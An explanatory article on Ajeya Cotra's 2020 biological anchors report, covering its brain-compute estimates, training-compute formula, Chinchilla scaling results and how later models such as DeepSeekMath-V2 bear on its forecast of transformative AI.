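# The biological anchors framework for forecasting transformative AI

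## What does the biological anchors model forecast, and how do its parts fit together?

The biological anchors framework is a method for forecasting when artificial intelligence will transform the world economy. Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set it out in a draft report in 2020. The "anchors" are biological quantities that might indicate how much computation it takes to produce a mind, such as the processing that a human brain does between birth and adulthood, or that all animal nervous systems did over the course of evolution. From them, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI system that would transform the economy, and then when somebody would be able to pay for it. Her model put the chance of such a system at about 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

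In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander called the biological anchors model the "landmark" forecast of its period and credited Cotra with predicting the current AI boom, but judged that a date in the 2050s for transformative AI no longer seems plausible.

### Why a grant-maker wanted a date

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, funds work on the risks of advanced AI among other causes. In an interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), Cotra explained how the expected arrival date would affect that funding. In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, who led the organisation, had written that transformative AI had at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, by 2036. If a good argument supported that estimate, Open Philanthropy would put more money into AI relative to other threats to humanity's survival.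 It could also make more specific bets, because there was a fair chance that the important companies and kinds of AI system already existed. If transformative AI were 40 to 80 years away, slower work would make more sense, such as programmes for high-school students, since the people to reach would be those whose children might become AI researchers.

Cotra worked on the report mainly between May 2019 and July 2020, as she recalls in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022). It grew out of discussions with two of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors, Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and Dario Amodei, now the chief executive of Anthropic. In the report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), she says that the conclusions are hers and not theirs. She posted it as a draft on the forum LessWrong on 18 September 2020, and it remained one. In the accompanying note,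 *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she warned that the report might well contain errors and asked readers not to share the key charts on social media.

### What counts as transformative

Open Philanthropy uses "transformative AI" to mean AI that brings about a transition at least as large as the industrial revolution. Cotra quantified this as economic growth becoming about ten times faster, so that an economy that now doubles every 25 years would double every two and a half.

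This definition covers only effects. Cotra told Filan that this was deliberate, because it avoids arguments over whether an AI has feelings or must be a single program. But nobody can work out the cost of training "a large effect", so for the model she narrowed the target to a "transformative model", a single trained system that would bring about the transition if many copies of it were run. Her reference case was a virtual human, a program that could do a remote worker's job about as well, as cheaply and as quickly as the worker. Cotra thought this would be sufficient, though probably not necessary. She expected a real transformative model to be better than people at some things and to have gaps elsewhere.

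If a virtual human is enough, then the brain is a working example of a machine with the right abilities, and people can try to estimate how much computation it does. Cotra preferred this approach, which at least has a unit of measurement, to the more obvious method of plotting what AI could do in past decades and extending the line. She calls that method "subjective impressiveness extrapolation" and objects that nobody agrees on what the vertical axis should measure. She had heard some people argue that AI had automated only 0.1% of jobs, so transformative AI was a thousand years away, and others argue that AI had already mastered vision, movement, hearing and language and only had to put them together.

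### The units

That unit is the FLOP, one basic arithmetic operation on a computer, such as multiplying two numbers. The number of FLOP measures total work, while FLOP/s, or operations per second, measures speed. The numbers are so large that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For example, 10²⁵ is two orders of magnitude more than 10²³.

A neural network, the kind of program behind most current AI, contains many adjustable numbers called parameters. GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion of them. Training means running the network on many examples and adjusting the parameters so that its output improves. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes, and inference compute is what the finished model uses when it runs.

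Training a model takes far more computation than running it. GPT-3 runs on fairly modest machines, but training it on those machines would take tens to hundreds of years, according to Alexander's explanation of the report in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022).

The most compute-intensive training run of 2019 produced AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the video game StarCraft. Cotra estimated that the run used about 10²³ FLOP and cost around a million dollars. GPT-3 took a few times as much computation, so 10²³ FLOP is a reasonable approximation of the compute used to train the largest models of 2020.

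### From the anchors to a year

The model first estimates how much training compute researchers would need to build a transformative model with 2020 algorithms, given a few years to try. This estimate, called the 2020 training requirement, is a probability distribution based on six anchors. Three are based on the computation in a human childhood, the computation in all of evolution, and the amount of information in the human genome. The other three assume a network somewhat larger than the brain and differ in how much experience it must go through before getting feedback on its performance. The central estimates run from roughly 10²⁷ FLOP for childhood to 10⁴¹ for evolution. Cotra weighted the anchors by how plausible she found each one and reserved 10% of the probability for the possibility that none of them is enough.

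Most of the uncertainty comes from this step. Cotra told Filan that the resulting distribution spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The remaining steps are closer to ordinary trend extrapolation.

The model then lowers the compute requirement over time to account for algorithmic progress, as researchers find ways to reach the same performance with less computation. Cotra relied heavily on an OpenAI study of image recognition, in which the training compute needed for a fixed level of performance fell by a factor of 44 in about seven years. For transformative AI, she assumed slower progress, with the requirement halving every two to three years and a limit on the total reduction that varies by anchor.

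The model also assumes that computation gets cheaper. A dollar bought about 10¹⁷ FLOP in 2020. Cotra assumed this number would double every two and a half years and level off after growing by about six orders of magnitude, according to a walkthrough of the model by the research group Epoch AI.

For the model's budget, Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost about $1 billion in 2025. She then had spending double about every two years (two and a half in Filan's transcript) until it reached 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. The figure describes what a developer would pay if it believed it had a good chance of building an extraordinary system.

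The last step puts these together. For any year *t*, the model's output is

P(*t*) = Pr[ *R* / *A*(*t*) ≤ *S*(*t*) × *F*(*t*) ]

where *R* is the 2020 training requirement, *A* is the factor by which algorithms have improved since 2020, *S* is the largest amount anyone would spend on one run, and *F* is the FLOP that a dollar buys. The left side of the inequality is what a transformative model needs in that year, and the right side is what the biggest spender can buy.

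A simplified calculation for 2040, with smooth trends and round numbers, shows how the parts combine. Hardware price-performance has doubled eight times since 2020, so a dollar buys about 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Spending is about $100 billion, which buys 2.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. At the slower end of Cotra's range, algorithms become ten times more efficient per decade, or 100 times more efficient by 2040. The budget is therefore enough to train any model that would have needed up to 2.6 × 10³² FLOP with 2020 algorithms. The probability for 2040 is the share of the 2020 distribution of compute requirements that lies below that number. In the real model, each anchor has its own rate of algorithmic progress and the trends bend as they approach their limits, but the calculation works the same way.

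The example also shows why most of the compute requirements in the distribution were unaffordable in 2020. A requirement of 10³³ FLOP, near the middle of the range, would have cost ten quadrillion dollars at 2020 prices, about a hundred times the world's annual output. Growth in budgets, hardware price-performance and algorithmic efficiency must together close that gap. Because the three multiply, doubling any one of them has the same effect as doubling either of the others.

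### The output

Epoch AI gives the results as 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and about 78% by 2100. Cotra rounded the median to 2050 to avoid false precision. Other summaries differ slightly. In her 2022 *Two-year update*, Cotra recalled roughly 15% by 2036 and a median of about 2050. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, a summary for lay readers, Karnofsky gives more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

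The 2036 figure mattered most to Open Philanthropy, and it exceeded the 10% probability that Karnofsky had named in 2016. The organisation had already been acting on that assumption, so the report did not overturn its plans, but it did provide a detailed argument that could persuade outsiders. However, Cotra was less confident in her forecasts for early years such as 2036 than in her median.

These are probabilities that the computation for one very large training run will be affordable, which Cotra used as a stand-in for the arrival of transformative AI. She thought transformative AI could arrive earlier, if a collection of specialised systems transformed the economy before anyone could afford the single run, or later, if the computation became affordable before the necessary data and training environments were available.

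### Running a brain and training one

People had made forecasts from the brain's computing power long before Cotra. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, recounts his own in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004). In the early 1970s he estimated that the brain does about 10¹² operations per second, a million times as many as AI researchers' computers could do at the time. His advisor John McCarthy, a founder of the field, thought existing computers were powerful enough and that AI needed theoretical breakthroughs instead.

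In the mid-1980s Moravec recalculated the brain's computing power from the retina, whose function he could compare with computer vision programs. Scaling up to the whole brain gave him 10¹³ operations per second, and he predicted that a $10,000 computer would reach that speed by about 2020 or 2030. He later raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ but predicted that a $1,000 machine would reach it by about 2030, because computing costs had been falling faster. His 1998 paper on the subject was titled *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*

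The inventor Ray Kurzweil made the same kind of calculation in *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited* (2005), an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*. He estimated that 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to simulate what the brain does, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power around 2023. He thought simulating every connection in detail would need about 10¹⁹.

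All of these figures are computing speeds, which indicate when a cheap computer could run a program as demanding as the brain, if somebody had the program. Kurzweil knew that the software was the weak point. In Edge's *The Singularity*, he remarked that most observers accepted the hardware forecast, but that the availability of the software was "more controversial". Cotra told Filan that the older forecasters had placed human-level AI too early, between about 2010 and 2030, because they underestimated the resources needed to find the program. She said that others may have touched on this briefly, but that hers was the first thorough public treatment.

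In machine learning, finding the program means training, so the missing quantity is training compute. Alexander's Astral Codex Ten post mentions a Japanese supercomputer that does about 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Cotra's central guess is that a transformative model needs 10¹⁶ FLOP for each second of human-like thought, so that computer could run ten of them at once. But the lowest of her three estimates for training a brain-sized network is about 10³¹ FLOP, which would take the same computer about three million years.

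Cotra thought that leaving out the cost of training had split opinion into two camps. Some people noticed that brain-scale computers were already cheap and expected human-level AI any day. Others thought the current approach could never produce it and put it some 70 years off. Including the training cost made the years in between plausible, because a transformative model could be far more expensive than one brain-sized computer and still be affordable within a few decades. All six of her anchors still use an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, which she considered the most important number in the model.

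## How much does the brain compute, and how large a model does that suggest?

Cotra took her estimate of the brain's computing power from Joseph Carlsmith, a colleague at Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts, many of them neuroscientists, for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. He saw a less than 10% chance that more than 10²¹ FLOP/s is needed.

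Carlsmith estimated how much computation is enough to match the brain, which is easier than estimating the minimum. He compares this to working out how many bricks a bridge needs by counting the bricks in an existing one. That many bricks is enough, but a better design might use fewer. He also avoids claiming that the brain "runs at" 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, because people mean several things by a computer that is equivalent to a brain.

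### Counting signals between neurons

The brain has about 100 billion neurons, which signal to one another across junctions called synapses. When a neuron fires, an electrical spike travels down its output fibre to its synapses. At each synapse, the spike raises or lowers the voltage of the receiving neuron by an amount that depends on the synapse's strength. Much of learning consists of changes in those strengths.

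Carlsmith gave most weight to what he called the mechanistic method, which adds up the computation needed to imitate this signalling. The largest part of the sum is simple:

FLOP/s = synapses × spikes per synapse per second × FLOP per spike

- Low end: 10¹⁴ × 0.1 × 1 = 10¹³ FLOP/s
- High end: 10¹⁵ × 1 × 100 = 10¹⁷ FLOP/s

Carlsmith based his firing rate on an estimate of 0.1 to 2 spikes per second by the research group AI Impacts, rounding the top down to 1. Using 2 would only double the high end. The best evidence for such low rates is the brain's energy supply. The neuroscientist Peter Lennie calculated in 2003 that an average of 1.8 spikes per second per neuron would take more energy than the whole brain normally uses. Older estimates often used 10 or even 100 spikes per second. Kurzweil calculated about 10¹⁶ synaptic events per second by assuming that every connection could fire again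 after five milliseconds.

The low figure of one FLOP per spike assumes that the computer only adds the strength of the synapse to the voltage of the receiving neuron. The high figure of 100 allows for more detail. The researcher Sarpeshkar had allowed 40 FLOP to track how the effect of each spike rises and fades over 20 milliseconds, and Carlsmith wanted some margin above that.

A simulation must also work out when each neuron fires. Neurons are at least a thousand times rarer than synapses, so this looks cheap. But a simulation may have to update every neuron a thousand times a second, while the average synapse receives less than one spike in that time, and the two costs come out about equal. The cost per neuron depends on how much biological detail the simulation includes. Carlsmith scaled several options up to 100 billion neurons:

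| Model of one neuron | FLOP per step | Length of step | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple threshold function, as in artificial neural networks | 1 | 10 ms | 10¹³ |
| Izhikevich model, which reproduces the common firing patterns | 13 | 1 ms | 10¹⁵ |
| Hodgkin-Huxley model, which tracks electric currents through the cell membrane | 120 | 0.1 ms | 10¹⁷ |
| Deep neural network trained to copy a detailed simulated neuron | 10 million | 1 ms | 10²¹ |

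He thought the Hodgkin-Huxley model was already more than the job required and used it as the top of his range.

The deep network in the last row is the main evidence that Carlsmith's estimate might be far too low. In 2020 Beniaguev and colleagues tried to predict the output of a detailed simulation of one neuron from the cerebral cortex, and needed a network with seven layers to do it accurately. When they removed the currents through one type of receptor, a much smaller network with a single hidden layer was enough. Carlsmith gave the result some weight but not much, because it was a single unpublished finding and Beniaguev and colleagues themselves thought a smaller network might work. He also pointed out that predicting a system can take more computation than the system itself could ever perform, as when a supercomputer simulates a hurricane.

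Dario Amodei suggested an argument for lower estimates. A neuron receives its inputs along branching fibres called dendrites, which may do some processing of their own. Because the fibres form a tree, this processing can happen in no more places than there are inputs. Suppose a neuron sums 1,000 inputs and then applies one nonlinear function that takes 10 FLOP, for a total of 1,010. Splitting the inputs among ten branches, each with its own function, raises the total only to 1,120. However, this assumes that the simulation processes every input at every step. If it processes inputs only when spikes arrive but must still recompute each branch every millisecond, 100 or 1,000 branches per neuron could multiply the required computation a hundredfold or more.

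Learning takes additional compute, but Carlsmith's best guess was that 1 to 100 FLOP per spike would cover it too. In artificial networks, the standard training method takes about twice as much compute per step as running the network. He added almost nothing for the brain's other signals, such as the chemicals neurons release into the space around them, because these mostly act slowly and on whole groups of cells.

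These estimates could still be wrong by a lot. The worm *C. elegans* has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith found that experts often disagreed because some assumed a simple model was adequate until proven otherwise, while others assumed the biological detail mattered until proven otherwise. He warned that the people he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates.

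### Three checks on the synapse count

Carlsmith's functional method estimates the computation needed to do the job of a part of the brain that computers can already match, then scales up to the whole brain. Moravec's calculation from the retina is the best-known example. Carlsmith trusted this method less, since the retina may not resemble the rest of the brain and nobody knows exactly what the visual cortex does. He treated the estimates from the visual cortex as weak evidence that 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ is not much too low. Some recent neural-network models of retinal cells gave higher estimates, but he gave those even less weight.

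The limit method uses Landauer's principle from physics, which sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information. In 2016 Anders Sandberg, a researcher who has studied whole-brain simulation, combined this minimum with the brain's power use of about 20 watts to calculate that the brain can perform at most about 2 × 10²² irreversible operations per second. Carlsmith did not consider the argument conclusive, but it was one reason he thought matching the brain was unlikely to require more than 10²¹ FLOP/s.

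Finally, the communication method compares how fast information moves in brains and in computers. AI Impacts used it to estimate 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith had not vetted the estimate and included it mainly to encourage further work.

The four methods broadly agree, but the 10¹⁵ estimate depends mostly on the synapse count. Many earlier estimates are similar because they also multiply synapses by firing rates. Carlsmith notes that if this approach is mistaken, none of them is a good guide.

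### From 10¹⁵ FLOP/s to 300 trillion parameters

Cotra set her central estimate for a transformative model ten times higher, at 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person does in one second. In an example of Cotra's that Epoch AI quotes, this is the time a language model takes to process about three or four words, since people typically read that many in a second. A model that does a thousand times as many FLOP/s as the brain but reads 3,000 to 4,000 words per second therefore uses the same computation per subjective second as a person.

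Cotra converted computation into model size using the ratio between the two in existing neural networks. Each time a network processes an input, which researchers call a forward pass, it uses a roughly fixed number of FLOP per parameter. The simplest networks use about two, one multiplication and one addition. For typical designs, she estimated between 1 and 100.

She then estimated that a model working at human speed would make 0.1 to 10 passes per second. If parameters are like synapses, each should be used about as often as a synapse receives a spike, which is 0.1 to 2 times a second. A language model that handles one word or word fragment per pass would need a few passes per second, since people speak about 2.5 words per second and read about four. Matching human reaction times, which are about 250 milliseconds on average and 100 milliseconds for fighter pilots, would take four to ten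 passes per second.

Multiplying the ranges gives between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per parameter per second. A model that runs on 10¹⁶ FLOP/s would therefore have between 10¹³ and 10¹⁷ parameters. Cotra leaned towards the smaller sizes, because smaller models need less training data and researchers would try to use less of it. She divided 10¹⁶ by about 30 to get a central estimate of 3 × 10¹⁴ (300 trillion) parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had.

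The parameter estimate is also close to the number of synapses in the brain, but this is weak confirmation because the calculation started from the synapse count. Carlsmith multiplied the number of synapses by their firing rate, and Cotra divided by a similar rate to get parameters.

The ratio of computation to size also varies more than these ranges suggest. Cotra mentions the chess computer Deep Blue, which did an enormous amount of computation with few learned parameters. At the other extreme, Google's GShard was a "mixture-of-experts" model, which uses only a small fraction of its parameters on each pass.

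### The penalty for human engineering

Cotra includes the extra factor of ten between the brain and the model to allow for the state of AI design in 2020. Evolution had hundreds of millions of years to improve nervous systems, while engineers had been training large neural networks for about a decade. The factor raises both the parameter count and the compute needed to run the model, so it raises the compute needed for training by more than tenfold.

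According to Alexander's 2022 post, one source for the adjustment was Paul Christiano's comparison of machines with the natural organs or organisms that do similar jobs. A dialysis machine draws about 170 watts averaged over the week, while he guessed that a kidney uses about half a watt. Solar panels convert sunlight slightly more efficiently than plants do, but they take about 4,000 days to produce the energy their price would buy, while the fastest-growing water plants can double in half a day. For computing, he compared a brain doing 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 20 watts with Nvidia's V100 chip, which does about 5 × 10¹³ on 300 watts. The brain came out about 300 times more efficient, which he cut to between 10 and 100 times after correcting for differences in precision and communication.

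Overall, he thought human artifacts typically needed two to three orders of magnitude more energy or mass than their natural counterparts for the same performance. The gap in manufacturing cost was a further two to four orders of magnitude.

Christiano called for a more representative sample, and many of his inputs were guesses. For example, he estimated the kidney's energy use from its share of body weight. He could also compare only organs that somebody had tried to replace. As he noted, a machine a hundred times less efficient than the organ would often be useless as an implant, so nobody builds one, and his list may omit the largest efficiency gaps.

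A bigger problem is that the comparison doesn't measure what Cotra needed to know, which was how many more FLOP an AI of 2020 would use than a brain to do the same thinking. The energy use of a dialysis machine has no clear bearing on that. Even Christiano's V100 comparison does not help, because it assumes that the brain does 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and measures how much electricity a chip uses per FLOP, not how many FLOP a program needs.

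David Schneider-Joseph, a commenter on Astral Codex Ten, made a related objection in 2026, which Alexander reposted in *Open Thread 422* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He quoted Cotra's estimate that AI was "~2.5 OOM worse [than the brain], +/- 1 OOM". He noted that it came from reference points such as kidneys, leaves and the V100, most of which had little to do with machine learning in 2020 and would have given much the same answer 20 years earlier or later. Alexander found the point interesting and asked whether everyone had missed it.

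The objection matters because the model counts algorithmic progress only from 2020 onwards. If the starting penalty would have been the same in 2000, it cannot reflect how good the algorithms of 2020 were. The V100 comparison would have been different in 2000, when chips were far less efficient, but the model already counts better chips in the price of computation.

However, the model's central figure uses only one order of magnitude, not the 2.5 that Schneider-Joseph criticised. Alexander's 2022 post explains that Cotra combined the comparison with nature and a second comparison, between AI systems and animals whose brains do a similar amount of computation. AlphaStar, for example, used about as much computation as a honeybee and struck her as about equally impressive. Taken literally, that implies no penalty, so one order of magnitude is a compromise. The animal comparison at least depends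 on the AI of the time. But Alexander asked what the two were supposed to be equally impressive at, "Winning multiplayer online games? Stinging people?" The bee comparison has the same weakness as the "subjective impressiveness" forecasts that Cotra had rejected.

### Later estimates and the size of recent models

Later work has not produced a consensus on the brain's FLOP/s. The post *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* starts from Carlsmith's mechanistic method and argues for modestly lower numbers. It also treats the brain's computation as a good upper bound on what human-level AI needs. This doesn't directly contradict Cotra, who was asking about 2020 algorithms, not the best possible ones. The post also cites the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that human-level AI needs very little computation, and a forecast on the prediction site Metaculus that was orders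 of magnitude higher than the post's own estimate.

Recent models are a more direct test of Cotra's central estimate of 300 trillion parameters. Most leading companies do not publish the size of their models, but some Chinese developers do. DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, has about 685 billion parameters, more than 400 times fewer than Cotra's estimate. Like GShard, it is a mixture-of-experts model, and it uses only about 37 billion parameters on each pass. At two FLOP per parameter and about five word fragments per subjective second, it needs roughly 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second, about 2,500 times less than Carlsmith's figure for the brain and 25,000 times less than Cotra's for a transformative model.

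Carlsmith's examples of tasks the brain can perform include earning a perfect score on new problems from the Putnam, a hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam by generating and checking many candidate proofs for each problem, so it used far more computation per answer than the amount per word suggests. With thousands of attempts, the total could approach what Cotra's 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second would allow. The model's parameter count is therefore clearer evidence against her estimate than its computation is, at least for mathematics, which is only one part of what a virtual human would have to do.

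## How does a brain-sized model become an estimate of training compute?

Cotra's central guess for a transformative model was 300 trillion parameters doing 10¹⁶ FLOP per subjective second. That describes the finished program. To estimate the cost of training it, Cotra used one formula:

Train FLOP = *F* × *H* × *K* × *P*^α

- *F* is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second.
- *H* is the effective horizon length, or how many subjective seconds of experience the model must process per training example to learn whether it did well.
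- *P* is the number of parameters.
- *K* and α are constants from scaling laws, the measured formulas that link a network's size, its training data and its performance. In a worked example, Cotra set them to 1,700 and 0.8.

The last part, *K* × *P*^α, is the number of training examples. Multiplying it by *H* gives the total experience in subjective seconds, and multiplying that by *F* gives the training compute in FLOP.

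The exponent α sets how quickly the need for data grows with network size. At 0.8, a network ten times larger needs about six times as many examples, whereas an exponent of 1 would require ten times as many. The number of examples per parameter therefore falls as networks grow. The formula gives about 22 examples per parameter for a network of 3 billion parameters, 10 for one the size of GPT-3 and 2 for one of 300 trillion.

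A larger network needs more training examples and more computation for each one. In Cotra's model, *F* is about 30 times *P*, so training compute grows as *P*^1.8. Making the network ten times larger multiplies training compute by about 63, which is why the tenfold penalty for human engineering matters so much.

GPT-3 allows a rough comparison between the formula and practice in 2020. For a language model, each token (a word or word fragment) serves as roughly one example. The formula gives about 1.7 trillion tokens for a network of GPT-3's size, but OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 300 billion, which by Cotra's estimate would still take a person about 3,000 years to read.

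### A network that learns new video games

Cotra used the formula to explain why nobody had trained a network by 2020 to learn an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. People take several hours to learn a new game well, and she assumed an effective horizon length of one subjective hour. She guessed that the network would have to be larger than the equivalent of a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's. That gave her 10¹¹ FLOP per subjective second and 3 billion parameters.

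- Examples: 1,700 × (3 × 10⁹)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁰
- Experience: 6.5 × 10¹⁰ × 3,600 ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁴ subjective seconds, or about 7 million years
- Training compute: 2.3 × 10¹⁴ × 10¹¹ ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

At 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar, the training run would cost about $200 million. Cotra was not surprised that nobody had paid this much for something with so little commercial value.

The formula in her report mistakenly has 10¹¹, the value of *F*, where *P* should be. With that value, the run would take about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP and cost $4 billion. Her printed answer of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP matches 3 billion parameters, so the mistake is probably only in the printed formula.

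The example is weak evidence for the formula, because any compute requirement too large for a research project would explain the missing result equally well. It does show how much computation training needs when each example takes an hour. The network is about 60 times smaller than GPT-3, but training it would take tens of times as much computation.

### Three estimates for a brain-sized network

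Cotra's biggest uncertainty was *H*. She thought any value from one subjective second to several subjective years was plausible, so she divided the range into three hypotheses, the three neural network anchors. The table compares her medians with the formula's results at central values: *F* = 10¹⁶, *P* = 3 × 10¹⁴, *K* = 1,700, α = 0.8 and the middle value of *H* for each anchor.

| Anchor | Middle value of *H* | Central values multiplied | Cotra's median |
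|---|---|---|---|
| Short horizon | 32 seconds | 2 × 10³² FLOP | 10³¹ FLOP |
| Medium horizon | 8.8 hours | 2 × 10³⁵ FLOP | 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP |
| Long horizon | 1 year | 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP | 10³⁸ FLOP |

The two columns differ by a factor of 2 to 20. Cotra sampled the inputs from wide probability distributions and took the median of their products, which need not equal the product of the inputs' central values. Epoch AI's summary gives slightly different medians, about 10³² for the short horizon and 10³⁷ for the long one.

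These gaps are small next to the seven orders of magnitude between the short-horizon and long-horizon medians. At 2020 prices, training would cost about one year of the world's economic output at the short-horizon median and about ten million years of it at the long-horizon median.

### Chinchilla

In March 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published a new measurement of how much data a language model needs. They trained over 400 models, with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. In one of their methods, they trained models of different sizes with the same amount of compute and found which size had the lowest prediction error. Repeating this with more compute showed how the best model size and amount of data grow together.

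They found that parameters and training tokens should grow in equal proportion, at about 20 tokens per parameter. With ten times the compute, a developer should train a model 3.2 times as large on 3.2 times as much data. An earlier study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI had recommended a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times as much data. In Cotra's notation, α is about 0.35 under the older result and 1 under the new one. She had used 0.8, which is closer to the new result.

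DeepMind tested the finding by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of compute as its earlier model Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters, a quarter as many as Gopher, and was trained on four times as much data. According to the paper's abstract, shared on the Alignment Forum by nostalgebraist (2022), in *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Chinchilla clearly outperformed Gopher, GPT-3 and other larger models on a wide range of tests.

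Under the new result, α becomes 1 and *K* becomes 20 in Cotra's model. A network of 300 trillion parameters then needs 6 × 10¹⁵ examples, about nine times as many as with her original constants. Both constants have to change together, because a *K* of 1,700 makes sense only with an exponent of 0.8. Raising α to 1 alone would multiply the data by almost 800.

In a comment on nostalgebraist's post, the AI researcher Jacob Hilton estimated a similar effect. He wrote that if transformative models are 100,000 times larger than the models of 2022, they would take ten times more compute to train than Cotra had estimated. He thought this would delay the forecast by a few years for people who trust the neural network anchors. nostalgebraist then recalled that Cotra's distribution for α was broad and already gave substantial weight to values of 1 or more, and concluded that the news mattered less than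 it had first seemed.

### A check without the horizon

The Chinchilla result also gives a simpler way to estimate the training compute for a brain-sized network that doesn't require *H*. Training a standard language model takes about six FLOP per parameter per token. Two are for the forward pass and about four for the backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the parameters.

- Tokens: 20 × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 6 × 10¹⁵
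- FLOP per token: 6 × 3 × 10¹⁴ = 1.8 × 10¹⁵
- Training compute: 6 × 10¹⁵ × 1.8 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 1.1 × 10³¹ FLOP

This is very close to Cotra's short-horizon median of 10³¹, but partly by luck. The Chinchilla calculation has nine times as many examples as the short-horizon row of the table, but each takes about 1/180 as much computation because it is a single token instead of 32 seconds of experience. These differences partly cancel out.

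The check supports an estimate of about 10³¹ FLOP to train a network of this size the way developers train language models. It doesn't test whether a transformative model has to be this large, because it takes the figure of 300 trillion parameters from Cotra. It also implies training on six quadrillion tokens, 20,000 times as many as OpenAI used for GPT-3.

### Did better training make the forecast later?

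Hilton's conclusion seems backwards, because Hoffmann and colleagues had found a way to get better models from the same compute, yet Cotra's forecast moved later. In the same discussion, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argued that transformative AI should arrive sooner, since developers now knew how to reach any given level of performance with less compute than they had thought.

nostalgebraist agreed with Kokotajlo about the real world, unless finding enough data became a problem, but also agreed with Hilton about the model. Cotra fixes the number of parameters by reference to the brain, so a discovery that each parameter needs more data can only raise the cost. As nostalgebraist put it, the model is always waiting for its "sufficiently expensive model", however good the cheaper ones become. Hilton replied that the finding would shorten the forecast only if it was worth several years of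 progress beyond what people already expected, and he didn't think it came close.

Kokotajlo responded by lowering the estimate of how many parameters a transformative model needs. With α at 1, training compute grows as the square of *P*, so a network of 30 trillion parameters would take about 10²⁹ FLOP to train, one hundredth as much as a network of 300 trillion.

Biology gives some reason to think the estimate should be lower. An engineer who wants a better network can enlarge it or train it on more data, and doubling either one adds the same amount of compute. For an animal, doubling the experience its brain learns from would mean a childhood twice as long, which raises the risk of dying before it reproduces. A larger brain needs more energy, but that may be less of a disadvantage. If so, evolution would have produced brains that are very large for the amount of experience they learn from,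 and a much smaller network could match them by training on much more data. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher in this way, with a smaller network and more training data.

A network of 300 trillion parameters trained in the Chinchilla proportions would be trained on far more data than a person experiences. At human reading speed, its training text would take over a million times as long to read as a 32-year-old has been alive.

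However, the argument assumes that brains and language models follow the same scaling law. Brains may learn more from each second of experience, in which case their size could suit the data they get. They also start life with a structure that evolution has already shaped, and a second of sight and sound contains more information than the few words a person can read in that time. So the Chinchilla result alone can't show that Cotra's parameter count is too high. DeepSeekMath-V2 is more direct evidence, because it has a far smaller network and got a near-perfect Putnam score.

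### Later measurements of the scaling law

Researchers have since found mistakes in the Chinchilla paper, but its ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter has held up. Epoch AI's *Chinchilla scaling: a replication attempt* (2024) found the problem in one of the three methods Hoffmann and colleagues used. This method fits an equation for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token. The equation adds three terms: a floor that scaling can't remove, a term that shrinks as the model grows, and a term that shrinks as the training data grows.

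The best way to divide a compute budget between parameters and data depends on how fast the parameter and data parts of the loss shrink. If they shrink at the same rate, data and parameters should grow in proportion and α is 1. In the original fit, the data part shrank more slowly, which implies an α of about 1.2. Scaling up from Chinchilla to a network of 300 trillion parameters would then take about five times as much data as it would with an α of 1. Epoch AI found that the original fit disagreed with the other two methods and that its error margins were far too narrow. Margins that narrow would have required hundreds of thousands of data points, and Hoffmann and colleagues had about 400. The corrected fit agrees with the other methods and with the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla.

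*Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) examined an ambiguity in the original paper about how many parameters its models had. Three ways of counting them gave totals that differed by up to 15.2%, but the choice made no meaningful difference to the scaling law or the recommended ratio.

Cotra's formula is harder to apply to mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeekMath-V2, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The Chinchilla experiments tested models that use every parameter for every token, so they don't show whether the amount of training data should depend on all the parameters or only the active ones. DeepSeekMath-V2 has 685 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, so the recommended amount could be 14 trillion tokens or 0.7 trillion.

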